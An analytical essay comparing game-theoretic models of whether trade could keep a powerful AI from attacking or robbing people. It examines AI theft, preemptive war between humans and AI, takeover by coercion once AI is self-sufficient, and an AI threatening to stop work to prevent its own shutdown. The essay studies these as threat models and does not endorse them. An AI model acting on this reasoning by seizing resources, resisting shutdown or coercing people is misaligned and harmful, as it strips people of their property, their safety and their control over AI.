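| Government can punish the AI | Punishment costs people less than the theft | Trade | Full theft |
| Rival AIs nearby | δ ≥ (S − T) / (S − s) | Partial theft every period | Full theft once, then smaller losses under a rival |
| One AI and no escape | δ ≥ (S − T) / (S − s) | Partial theft every period | Full theft every period |
| AI with one chance to steal | β ≥ I / E | Trade, with payment in advance | Subsistence, but no theft |

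Thompson says people's welfare worsens from each case to the next, but his payoffs only partly support this. People are clearly worse off once the government can't punish the AI. Losing the chance to leave makes no difference to their payoff if the AI is patient, but lowers it a great deal if the AI is impatient. In the last case their payoffs improve. They get their best outcome, trade, if the AI pays in advance, and even subsistence is better for them than being robbed.

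The last case probably looks so good because the AI has too few choices. It is strong enough to take anything people own, but it can't force them to mine or take back its payment once it has the zinc. An AI that could do either would have much less reason to trade honestly. Thompson treats cooperation in this case as a sign that it should be possible in many other desperate situations, but supporting that conclusion would require a model in which the AI can do both.

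### What if people's output loses its value?

According to Thompson, the worst outcome occurs only if the AI is impatient and people can neither punish it nor leave. But his model also assumes that the AI gains more from people who keep working than from taking over everything they use (T > s).

An AI with good enough machines could take the mines and run them itself, which would raise s. With S at 100 and T at 30, as before:

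| AI's payoff in each period after a full theft (s) | Lowest discount factor at which it takes only part |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.78 |
| 25 | 0.93 |
| 29 | 0.99 |
| 30 or more | None |

Once s reaches 30, the AI does better by stealing everything from people, however patient it is, because it gains more in the first period and does at least as well in every later period.

Thompson defends the assumption with the idea of comparative advantage. Even if an AI could mine zinc better than people, it might have more valuable uses for its computing power, such as designing spacecraft. It would then gain by leaving the mining to people. This explains why an AI might give people some work, but not why that work would be worth more to it than the land, energy and materials that people use. If the work were worth less, the AI would do better by taking those resources.

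Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, for instance through pollution. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, but it is hard to see what they could offer an AI that has no use for anything they own.

### Many small trades instead of one war

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, consider an AI of roughly human ability, which could do great harm but might lose a war. They argue that current law makes conflict with such an AI more likely. A company owns its AI and may delete or retrain it, which gives an AI with different goals a reason to resist. The AI can't keep what it earns or enforce promises made to it, so it has no lawful way to pursue those goals. Threats of punishment would do little to deter it, because it already expects the company to shut it down.

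They model the situation as a game in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone. An attack means an attempt to defeat the other side permanently. People could attack by shutting down the AI or changing its goals.

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

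The two sides face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each gets more by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked.

A legal right not to be deleted would not reliably solve the problem. In one version of the game, people exploit an obedient AI, and the two sides have 5,000 to divide. A split of 1,500 for the AI and 3,500 for people beats both the 1,000 the AI would get from mutual attack and the 3,000 people would get by leaving it alone. If the total were 3,999, no split could beat both amounts. People would also be tempted to withdraw the right later, because everything it gives the AI comes at their expense.

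Salib and Goldstein therefore propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. An AI might agree to design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. A court could enforce that agreement, but not a promise never to go to war, because the winner of a war might destroy the court.

In Salib and Goldstein's model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, while a successful attack is worth 5,000 and ends all trade. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, which is more than a successful attack is worth. They conclude that both sides do best by continuing to trade. This holds only if neither side knows in advance when trade will end. If they knew, each would have a reason to attack just before the other did.

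This calculation treats a gain in the distant future as equal to a gain today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally mean only that more trades are needed, but that is true only if the discount is very small. An endless series of trades is worth 3 / (1 − δ), which is more than 5,000 only if the discount factor δ is above 0.9994. If δ is 0.999, the whole series is worth 3,000, so no number of trades would be enough.

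The 0.9994 requirement is harder to meet when the two sides trade less often. With one trade a day, trade would still be worth more than a successful attack even if gains lost about a fifth of their value for each year of delay. With one trade a year, gains could lose at most 0.06 percent for each year of delay. The risk that trade will end for other reasons has the same effect as impatience. For example, an AI that thinks a future government may take away its rights will give less weight to trades that would happen after that government takes power.

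Fear of the other side is another difficulty. Salib and Goldstein describe cooperation as the dominant strategy once contracts are available, but a dominant strategy is best whatever the other side does. If the other side attacks, a side that trades gets 0 and a side that attacks gets 1,000. Mutual attack therefore remains a possible outcome of the game. Let V be the value of continued trade to each side and q the chance that the other side will trade rather than attack. Trading is the better choice if:

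qV ≥ 5,000q + 1,000(1 − q)

| Value of continued trade to each side | Lowest chance that the other will trade at which trading is better |
|---|---|
| 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 6,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 17% |
| 20,000 | 6% |

Each side must be almost certain of the other's peaceful intentions if trade is worth only slightly more than an attack, but a little trust is enough if trade is worth four times as much. This supports the basic idea behind the proposal, but the gains from trade have to be large, not just positive. The model also keeps the gains from an attack fixed at 5,000, when they might rise because years of trade would make both sides richer and leave more to seize.

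Salib and Goldstein cite evidence about states, including Oneal and Russett's 1999 study and Schneider and Barbieri's review of the research. They report that the review found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as finding the opposite, although such a count can't settle whether trade causes peace. Their other examples concern relations within and between communities. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomized experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. That experiment is better evidence of cause and effect, but it worked by changing voters' choices, whereas the proposal needs an AI to respond to incentives even if its goals never change.

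One objection to the proposal is that an AI could use its new rights to become more dangerous. Salib and Goldstein reply that if the rights affect an AI's behavior at all, they should make it more peaceful on balance. An AI with property would also have something to lose, so fines could deter it from fraud or violence. This answer is reasonable for an AI whose abilities stay the same, but in their example people pay the AI in computing power, which it could use to make itself more capable.

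### Would a settlement last?

In another paper, *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein is less hopeful about the same kind of AI. Applying the bargaining theory of war, Goldstein argues that the usual obstacles to a settlement would be especially serious. People and AIs might disagree about who would win, since test scores don't show how well an AI would fight and there has been no earlier war to learn from. Some people might also refuse to bargain because they assume that an AI will always obey.

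Shifting power would make a settlement harder to keep even if both sides agreed about their present strength. AIs improve as developers use more data and computing power, and Goldstein notes that some new abilities have appeared suddenly. AIs may also help build better AIs. People who expected to be overtaken would have the same reason to attack early as a declining state, and an AI that foresaw this would have a reason to attack first. Goldstein compares this with Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons.

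Some of the most important agreements between people and an AI would change the balance of power between them. Accepting an off switch would weaken the AI, while being allowed to improve itself would strengthen it. Even a limited right to improve itself would put it in a better position to demand more later.

Salib and Goldstein argue that contract rights avoid this problem because they create wealth for both sides. But as in the earlier example of a declining state, the stronger side could later demand more in return for continued trade. If δ is 0.9999 and people expect to gain 3 from every trade, peace is worth 30,000 to them, far more than a successful attack. If they expect a stronger AI to leave them only 0.3 from each trade, peace is worth 3,000 to them, less than a successful attack, even though trade can still create a great deal of wealth overall.

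Goldstein also thinks that a war between people and AIs would be hard to limit. Enemies often hold back at what the economist Thomas Schelling called focal points, which are limits that stand out to both sides, such as a river or a ban on poison gas. These limits work best when both sides have something similar to protect. An AI may have no cities or civilians, and its data centers may be inside human cities. Goldstein represents the choice with these payoffs:

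| | Other side fights a total war | Other side fights a limited war |
|---|---|---|
| **Fight a total war** | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| **Fight a limited war** | 0 | 0.4 |

Each side should limit its attacks only if it thinks there is at least a 50 percent chance that the other will do the same. Without a clear limit that both recognize, neither may be that confident. The trading game also depends on trust, and there contract law could provide such a limit. If people and AIs had traded under the same rules for years, both would recognize a seizure of property as a breach. That might help them keep the peace, but it would not give them a way to limit a war once the courts had stopped working.

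Goldstein draws on the history of wars throughout the paper but says little about research on trade and war. From a textbook by Jack Levy and William R. Thompson, he takes the claim that trading partners fight less and the suggestion that a rising power with a productive trading relationship may have less reason to demand new terms. We can't infer from either point how large the effect would be for an AI whose power was growing quickly.

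Beyond trade, he suggests measuring AIs' abilities more accurately, limiting how fast they improve, and perhaps giving them a territory of their own, such as Antarctica, so that both sides would have a border to respect. He also supports property and contract rights as a way to increase trade. Those rights could undermine the limit on improvement if AIs spend their earnings on becoming more powerful. The limit would then have to cover the computing power that an AI can buy as well as what its developer gives it.

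## Which findings about states carry over to a powerful AI?

We can learn almost nothing about a powerful AI from the size of trade's effect among states, but some of the reasons for the effect may still apply. Trade gives a government a reason to avoid war only under certain conditions, and we can ask whether each would hold between people and an AI. Most would hold better for an AI that still needs people to keep it running than for one that doesn't.

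| Condition | Evidence from states |
|---|---|
| The partner is costly to replace | Europe replaced most of its Russian gas within two years, while Gazprom found no comparable buyer |
| Seizure yields less than exchange | Rich neighbors fight less, perhaps because skills and credit are hard to conquer |
| Neither side can win cheaply | Trade reduces conflict most clearly between countries of similar size |
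| Both sides expect trade to last | Japan chose war in 1941 after its leaders gave up hope of buying American oil |
| Each side can read the other's costly threats | Financially open countries have fewer disputes, though few officials seem to learn from markets |

Today's AI systems own nothing and do not take part in trade as parties. When a customer pays for an AI's work, the money goes to the company that runs it. The comparison with states therefore concerns a future AI that could keep what it earned, or at least control resources of its own.

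### Could an AI replace people as partners?

An AI could tell people what work it wanted done and what they would get for it. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, argues that people don't hire ants because they can't tell ants these things. This is a reply to people who doubt that an AI would trade with us, who sometimes point out that we don't trade with ants. Grace argues that ants could do a lot of work worth paying for, such as cleaning pipes and mending small cracks. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day. Grace guesses that $5 a day would be enough to hire them, and that they could keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean for less than a human cleaner would charge.

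This is a good reason to reject the comparison with ants, but communication only makes trade possible, not worthwhile. Ants can do things that people can't, but Grace concedes that AI systems will probably be able to do everything people do eventually. Her simplest example of a trade also shows how little a bargain may protect the weaker side. If people could talk to ants, they could offer them honey to leave a house, or offer not to kill them if they left. Ants that leave to save their lives have still lost the house. If one government made the second offer to another, the Correlates of War coders would record it as a threat to use force.

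*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) raises the possibility that an AI might be able to eliminate people and replace them with a better trading partner. This has no real parallel among states. Russia could look for other buyers for its gas, but it couldn't manufacture one. In Martin, Mayer and Thoenig's model, a country loses less by fighting an opponent if it trades with third countries, and an AI that could build its own partners would always have others to trade with.

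People could lose their place in the economy without an AI attacking anyone. Sotala and Yampolskiy borrow an example from the economic historian Gregory Clark. About 3.25 million horses worked in Britain in 1901, but fewer than two million were left by 1924, after engines had taken over much of their work. At a low enough wage, every horse could have kept its job, but that wage wouldn't have paid for its feed. A comment on *Will we ever run out of new jobs* applies the same reasoning to people. An AI might gain a little by hiring them, yet pay them less than they need to live on.

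Grace and her critics disagree less than they seem to, because she expects a period in which people are still useful in many niche ways, and Sotala and Yampolskiy describe what could happen when that period ends. How long it lasts depends on what AI systems need from people.

### What do AI systems still need people for?

Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, proposes a milestone that makes this easier to discuss. Cotra, who works at the AI testing organization METR, calls a population of AI systems self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every person had died. It would need the machines to maintain its power supply and produce its chips, as well as the ability to operate them. AI systems do not have this ability in 2026, and they depend on people in several ways:

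| Need | What people do | Is the need shrinking? |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Run power plants and replace broken parts | Slowly, because robots would have to do the repairs |
| Chips | Run and repair factories, often using knowledge that nobody has written down | Partly, as companies automate routine work |
| Buildings and materials | Build data centers and mine quartz and metals | Slowly, for the same reason as electricity |
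| Research | Choose what to work on and judge the results | Quickly, because AI companies are automating as much of it as they can |

Chips need continual replacement because they wear out. AI Impacts, a research group, estimates that the processors that run AI systems last about five to seven years. If they last six years and their ages are evenly spread, about a sixth would fail each year, and half would be gone after three years without replacements. A breakdown in the power supply would probably stop them much sooner. The chip supply chain also depends on a few companies in different parts of the world.

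In the interview *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and robotics, debate when AI will be self-sufficient. Cotra thinks this will more likely than not happen within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years. They agree that today's humanoid robots aren't very useful. Cotra thinks the main problem is the software that controls them, which is improving quickly. Lee thinks robots also need better hands and must run for years without expensive repairs.

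Cotra suggests that factories may be making about 10,000 humanoid robots a year. If they doubled their output every year and no robots broke, they would have made a million robots after seven years and 100 million after fourteen. Cotra thinks an AI civilization of reasonable size would need millions of machines, while Lee talks about 100 million or a billion. Much of their disagreement is about how many robots an AI civilization would need and how often they would break down.

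Lee also doubts that AI systems would know enough. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories, even with all the machines and textbooks. Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems on what those workers know because doing so is profitable. If she is right, trade will itself make people easier to replace, because companies gain more from automating scarce human skills when they have to pay more for them.

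An AI that needed some people might not need most of them. Cotra and Lee discuss a society in which an AI makes the decisions and people with cameras and earpieces do the remaining physical work. Cotra suggests that a few thousand people might be enough, while Lee thinks it would take far more, perhaps tens of millions. Even 50 million people would be less than 1 percent of the world's population, and the AI would have no economic reason to protect the rest.

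A powerful AI also would not have to pay the people it needed. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep control of it while people still did important physical tasks, because the AIs could manipulate or coerce those people. Dependence on people is a better safeguard against extinction than against takeover. According to The Sociable, a technology news site, a report by the research organization RAND says that to wipe people out, an AI would need, among other things, to be able to survive and operate without human maintainers.

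### Would taking be worth more than trading?

Gartzke argued that development reduces conflict between neighbors because a conqueror can seize land more easily than skills. *AGI and war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI could reverse this. The United States could perhaps defeat Mexico, but most of the value of Mexico's output comes from people's work, and an occupying army would struggle to make them work. If AI could do the same work more cheaply, wages would fall to the cost of running an AI. People would then live off their property, which is much easier to steal than their labor. A conqueror could take the land and minerals, replace the population with copies of its own AIs, and keep most of the benefits of trade.

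In this example, the attacker is a country that uses AI. If the argument is right, cheap AI labor could weaken peace between rich countries even if no AI pursued goals of its own.

But an attacker would gain only what it could use. Bank deposits and shares could become worthless after a conquest, as Angell argued, while mines and power plants would keep their value if somebody could run them. An AI that still needed people to run them would gain little by seizing them, and the owners could wreck the equipment first. Seizure is therefore likely to become attractive at about the time an AI can run them without people.

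Some expect comparative advantage to protect people even then. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* tests this with an example. A person needs 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video. An AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person makes a video and trades it for two hamburgers, the person saves 10,000 joules and the AI saves 10, so both prefer trading to being left alone. But the AI could have made 500 videos with the energy the person used for one.

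The post assumes that the person makes 100 videos and that the world lasts only one day. It concludes that the AI would try to steal the energy even with a 1 in 50,000 chance of success. But by the post's own numbers, trade would save the AI 1,000 joules and a successful theft would gain it a million, so theft is worth trying only if the chance of success is above 1 in 1,000.

A penalty for failure would protect the person far more than the trade does. If the AI lost 100,000 joules when a theft failed, the necessary chance of success would rise to about 9 percent. This supports the starting point of Thompson's model, in which an AI trades because a government can punish theft. According to a comment on *Comparative advantage and AI*, the economic theory doesn't settle the matter because it compares trade only with being left alone, and assumes that each side could choose that.

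### What if the AI could win cheaply?

In bargaining theory, a settlement is possible because both sides lose something by fighting. When one side is much stronger, a settlement may still be possible, but it would be very bad for the weaker side. Suppose that people and an AI dispute resources worth 100. The AI has a 99 percent chance of winning a war, and its losses from fighting would be worth only 1. It can expect 0.99 × 100 − 1 = 98 from fighting, so people can keep at most 2 by agreement. If the AI would also lose trade worth 5 by going to war, people could keep at most 7.

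If a government surrendered everything without being threatened, a researcher would count that as peace, because there was no dispute. This matters less among states, because even weak ones usually keep their territory and most of their wealth. For people facing a much stronger AI, the absence of war could be a poor measure of safety.

People could also lose their property through trade itself. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that a much smarter AI could respect property rights and still persuade people to make a series of bad bargains, or sell them addictive products. Trade between states has fewer such dangers because each government employs experts about as able as the other's.

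Goldstein limits his analysis of war to AIs of roughly human ability for a related reason. As one side becomes overwhelmingly stronger, the losses it would suffer from fighting approach zero, which leaves little for a strategic model to explain. He compares this to a person stepping on an anthill.

An AI's strength would also depend on whether it acted alone. Many separate AI systems might struggle to agree on a plan, and Goldstein suggests varying their designs to make coordination harder. If that worked, an attack would remain risky even if the AIs could win together. Trade would then be a stronger restraint, because an AI that doubted its allies would be giving up a sure income for an uncertain victory.

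### Would both sides expect the trade to last?

Copeland's theory that states fight when they expect to lose trade may apply to people as well as to an AI, since people could be the side losing power.

In an invented example, people and an AI dispute a resource worth 100 a year for two years. People have an 80 percent chance of winning a war now, but the AI is improving, so their chance will be 10 percent next year. Each side loses 10 if they fight, and the winner keeps the resource.

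value of war now to people = 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150

Without a war, people can have the whole resource, worth 100, in the first year. In the second year, the AI could expect 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80 from fighting. It won't accept less, so people can keep at most 20.

value of the best peace to people = 100 + 20 = 120

People therefore do better by attacking now. Next, suppose that peace also brings trade worth 20 a year to people and nothing to the AI, and that war would end this trade.

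| What people expect | Value of peace | Better choice for people |
|---|---|---|
| No trade | 120 | War |
| Trade in both years | 160 | Peace |
| Trade in the first year only | 140 | War |
| Trade in both years, but the AI takes the whole resource in the second | 140 | War |

The trade prevents the war only if people think the trade has at least a 50 percent chance of continuing into the second year. They must also believe that the AI won't use its new strength to take everything else. In this example, trade restrains people rather than the AI, which has only a 20 percent chance of winning today and would prefer to wait.

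Slowing the change in power would work too. If people's chance of winning fell only to 40 percent, the AI could expect 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 from a war in the second year. People could then keep 50, so even without trade, peace would be worth 150 to people, the same as war. This fits a finding by the political scientist Jack Levy, which Goldstein cites, that the motive for a preventive war is much weaker if the rising side has limited room to grow.

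Forecasts of when an AI could become self-sufficient are also forecasts of when it would stop needing trade with people. Someone who shares Cotra's view might expect a decade of useful trade, after which people would depend on the AI's goodwill. Someone who agrees with Lee would expect trade to last for decades and have less reason to fear the near future. Governments that agree about what an AI can do today could therefore still disagree about whether to attack it.

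### Could people and an AI read each other's threats?

Gartzke, Li and Boehmer argue that a government can signal that it is serious by accepting a loss that a bluffing government would avoid. An AI might do this by refusing paid work, but the refusal would tell people something only if they knew how much the AI wanted the payment. Today's systems have no income to give up, and an AI that needed very little from people could refuse to work whether or not it was prepared to fight.

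Goldstein adds that developers poorly understand how AI systems reach their decisions. An AI might gain more from bluffing than a government would, because people are already unsure what it can do. It may also act in a fraction of a second, leaving no time for a slow economic signal to build up. In 1911, by contrast, investors had weeks to withdraw their money from Germany, and its government had time to respond.

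People's signals might be easier to read. If a government shut down profitable data centers, an AI could see how much money the government was giving up. But it could also take the shutdown as the start of an attack, since losing the data centers would weaken the AI.

Better methods for interpreting AI systems could help people tell a bluff from a real threat. Goldstein also suggests designing AIs to analyze information much as people do, so that both sides would be more likely to agree on who would win. Losing market signals would probably matter less than the failure of the other conditions, because Dafoe and Kelsey found that such signals explain little of the peace between states.

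### How far can evidence about states be stretched?

Bargaining theory carries over better than the statistics do. It assumes only that two parties want the same thing and would both lose something by fighting. The parties to a commitment problem don't have to be governments, and the participants in Abbink, Dong and Huang's experiment fought more when the shift in power was larger. We can use the theory to work out which changes would make a war between people and an AI more or less likely, but not to estimate how likely a war is unless we know what the AI wants and what it would lose by fighting.

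The statistical estimates all come from pairs of states. Researchers have no record of disputes between people and a powerful AI, and they couldn't calculate an AI's trade dependence because it has no GDP. There is no reason to expect Feng and colleagues' average of 30 percent, for example, to apply to an AI.

An average can also hide the cases that matter most here. Suppose that 1,000 pairs of countries each have a 1 percent annual risk of a dispute, and that trade halves the risk for 990 of them but doubles it for the ten most unequal pairs. The expected number of disputes falls from 10 a year to 5.15, so a study of all 1,000 pairs would find that trade cut disputes by almost half. But the ten pairs that trade made more dangerous would be the closest comparison to people and a much stronger AI, though still not a very close one. As *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* notes, countries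 rarely have an advantage in everything, an invader damages much of what it wants to take, and leaders have to persuade their own public to support a war.

The last of these differences weakens any explanation of the commercial peace that relies on pressure from voters, exporters or banks. A single AI would not answer to any of them. In a group of AIs, some might have more to lose than others, but nobody knows whether those AIs would influence the rest.

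The human side would still have such lobbies. Companies that profited greatly from an AI would have reason to oppose restrictions on it. Like the rival states that Papayoanou described, an AI could exploit this by threatening to stop work if a government considered shutting it down. The more the economy relied on that work, the harder it would be for the government to act.
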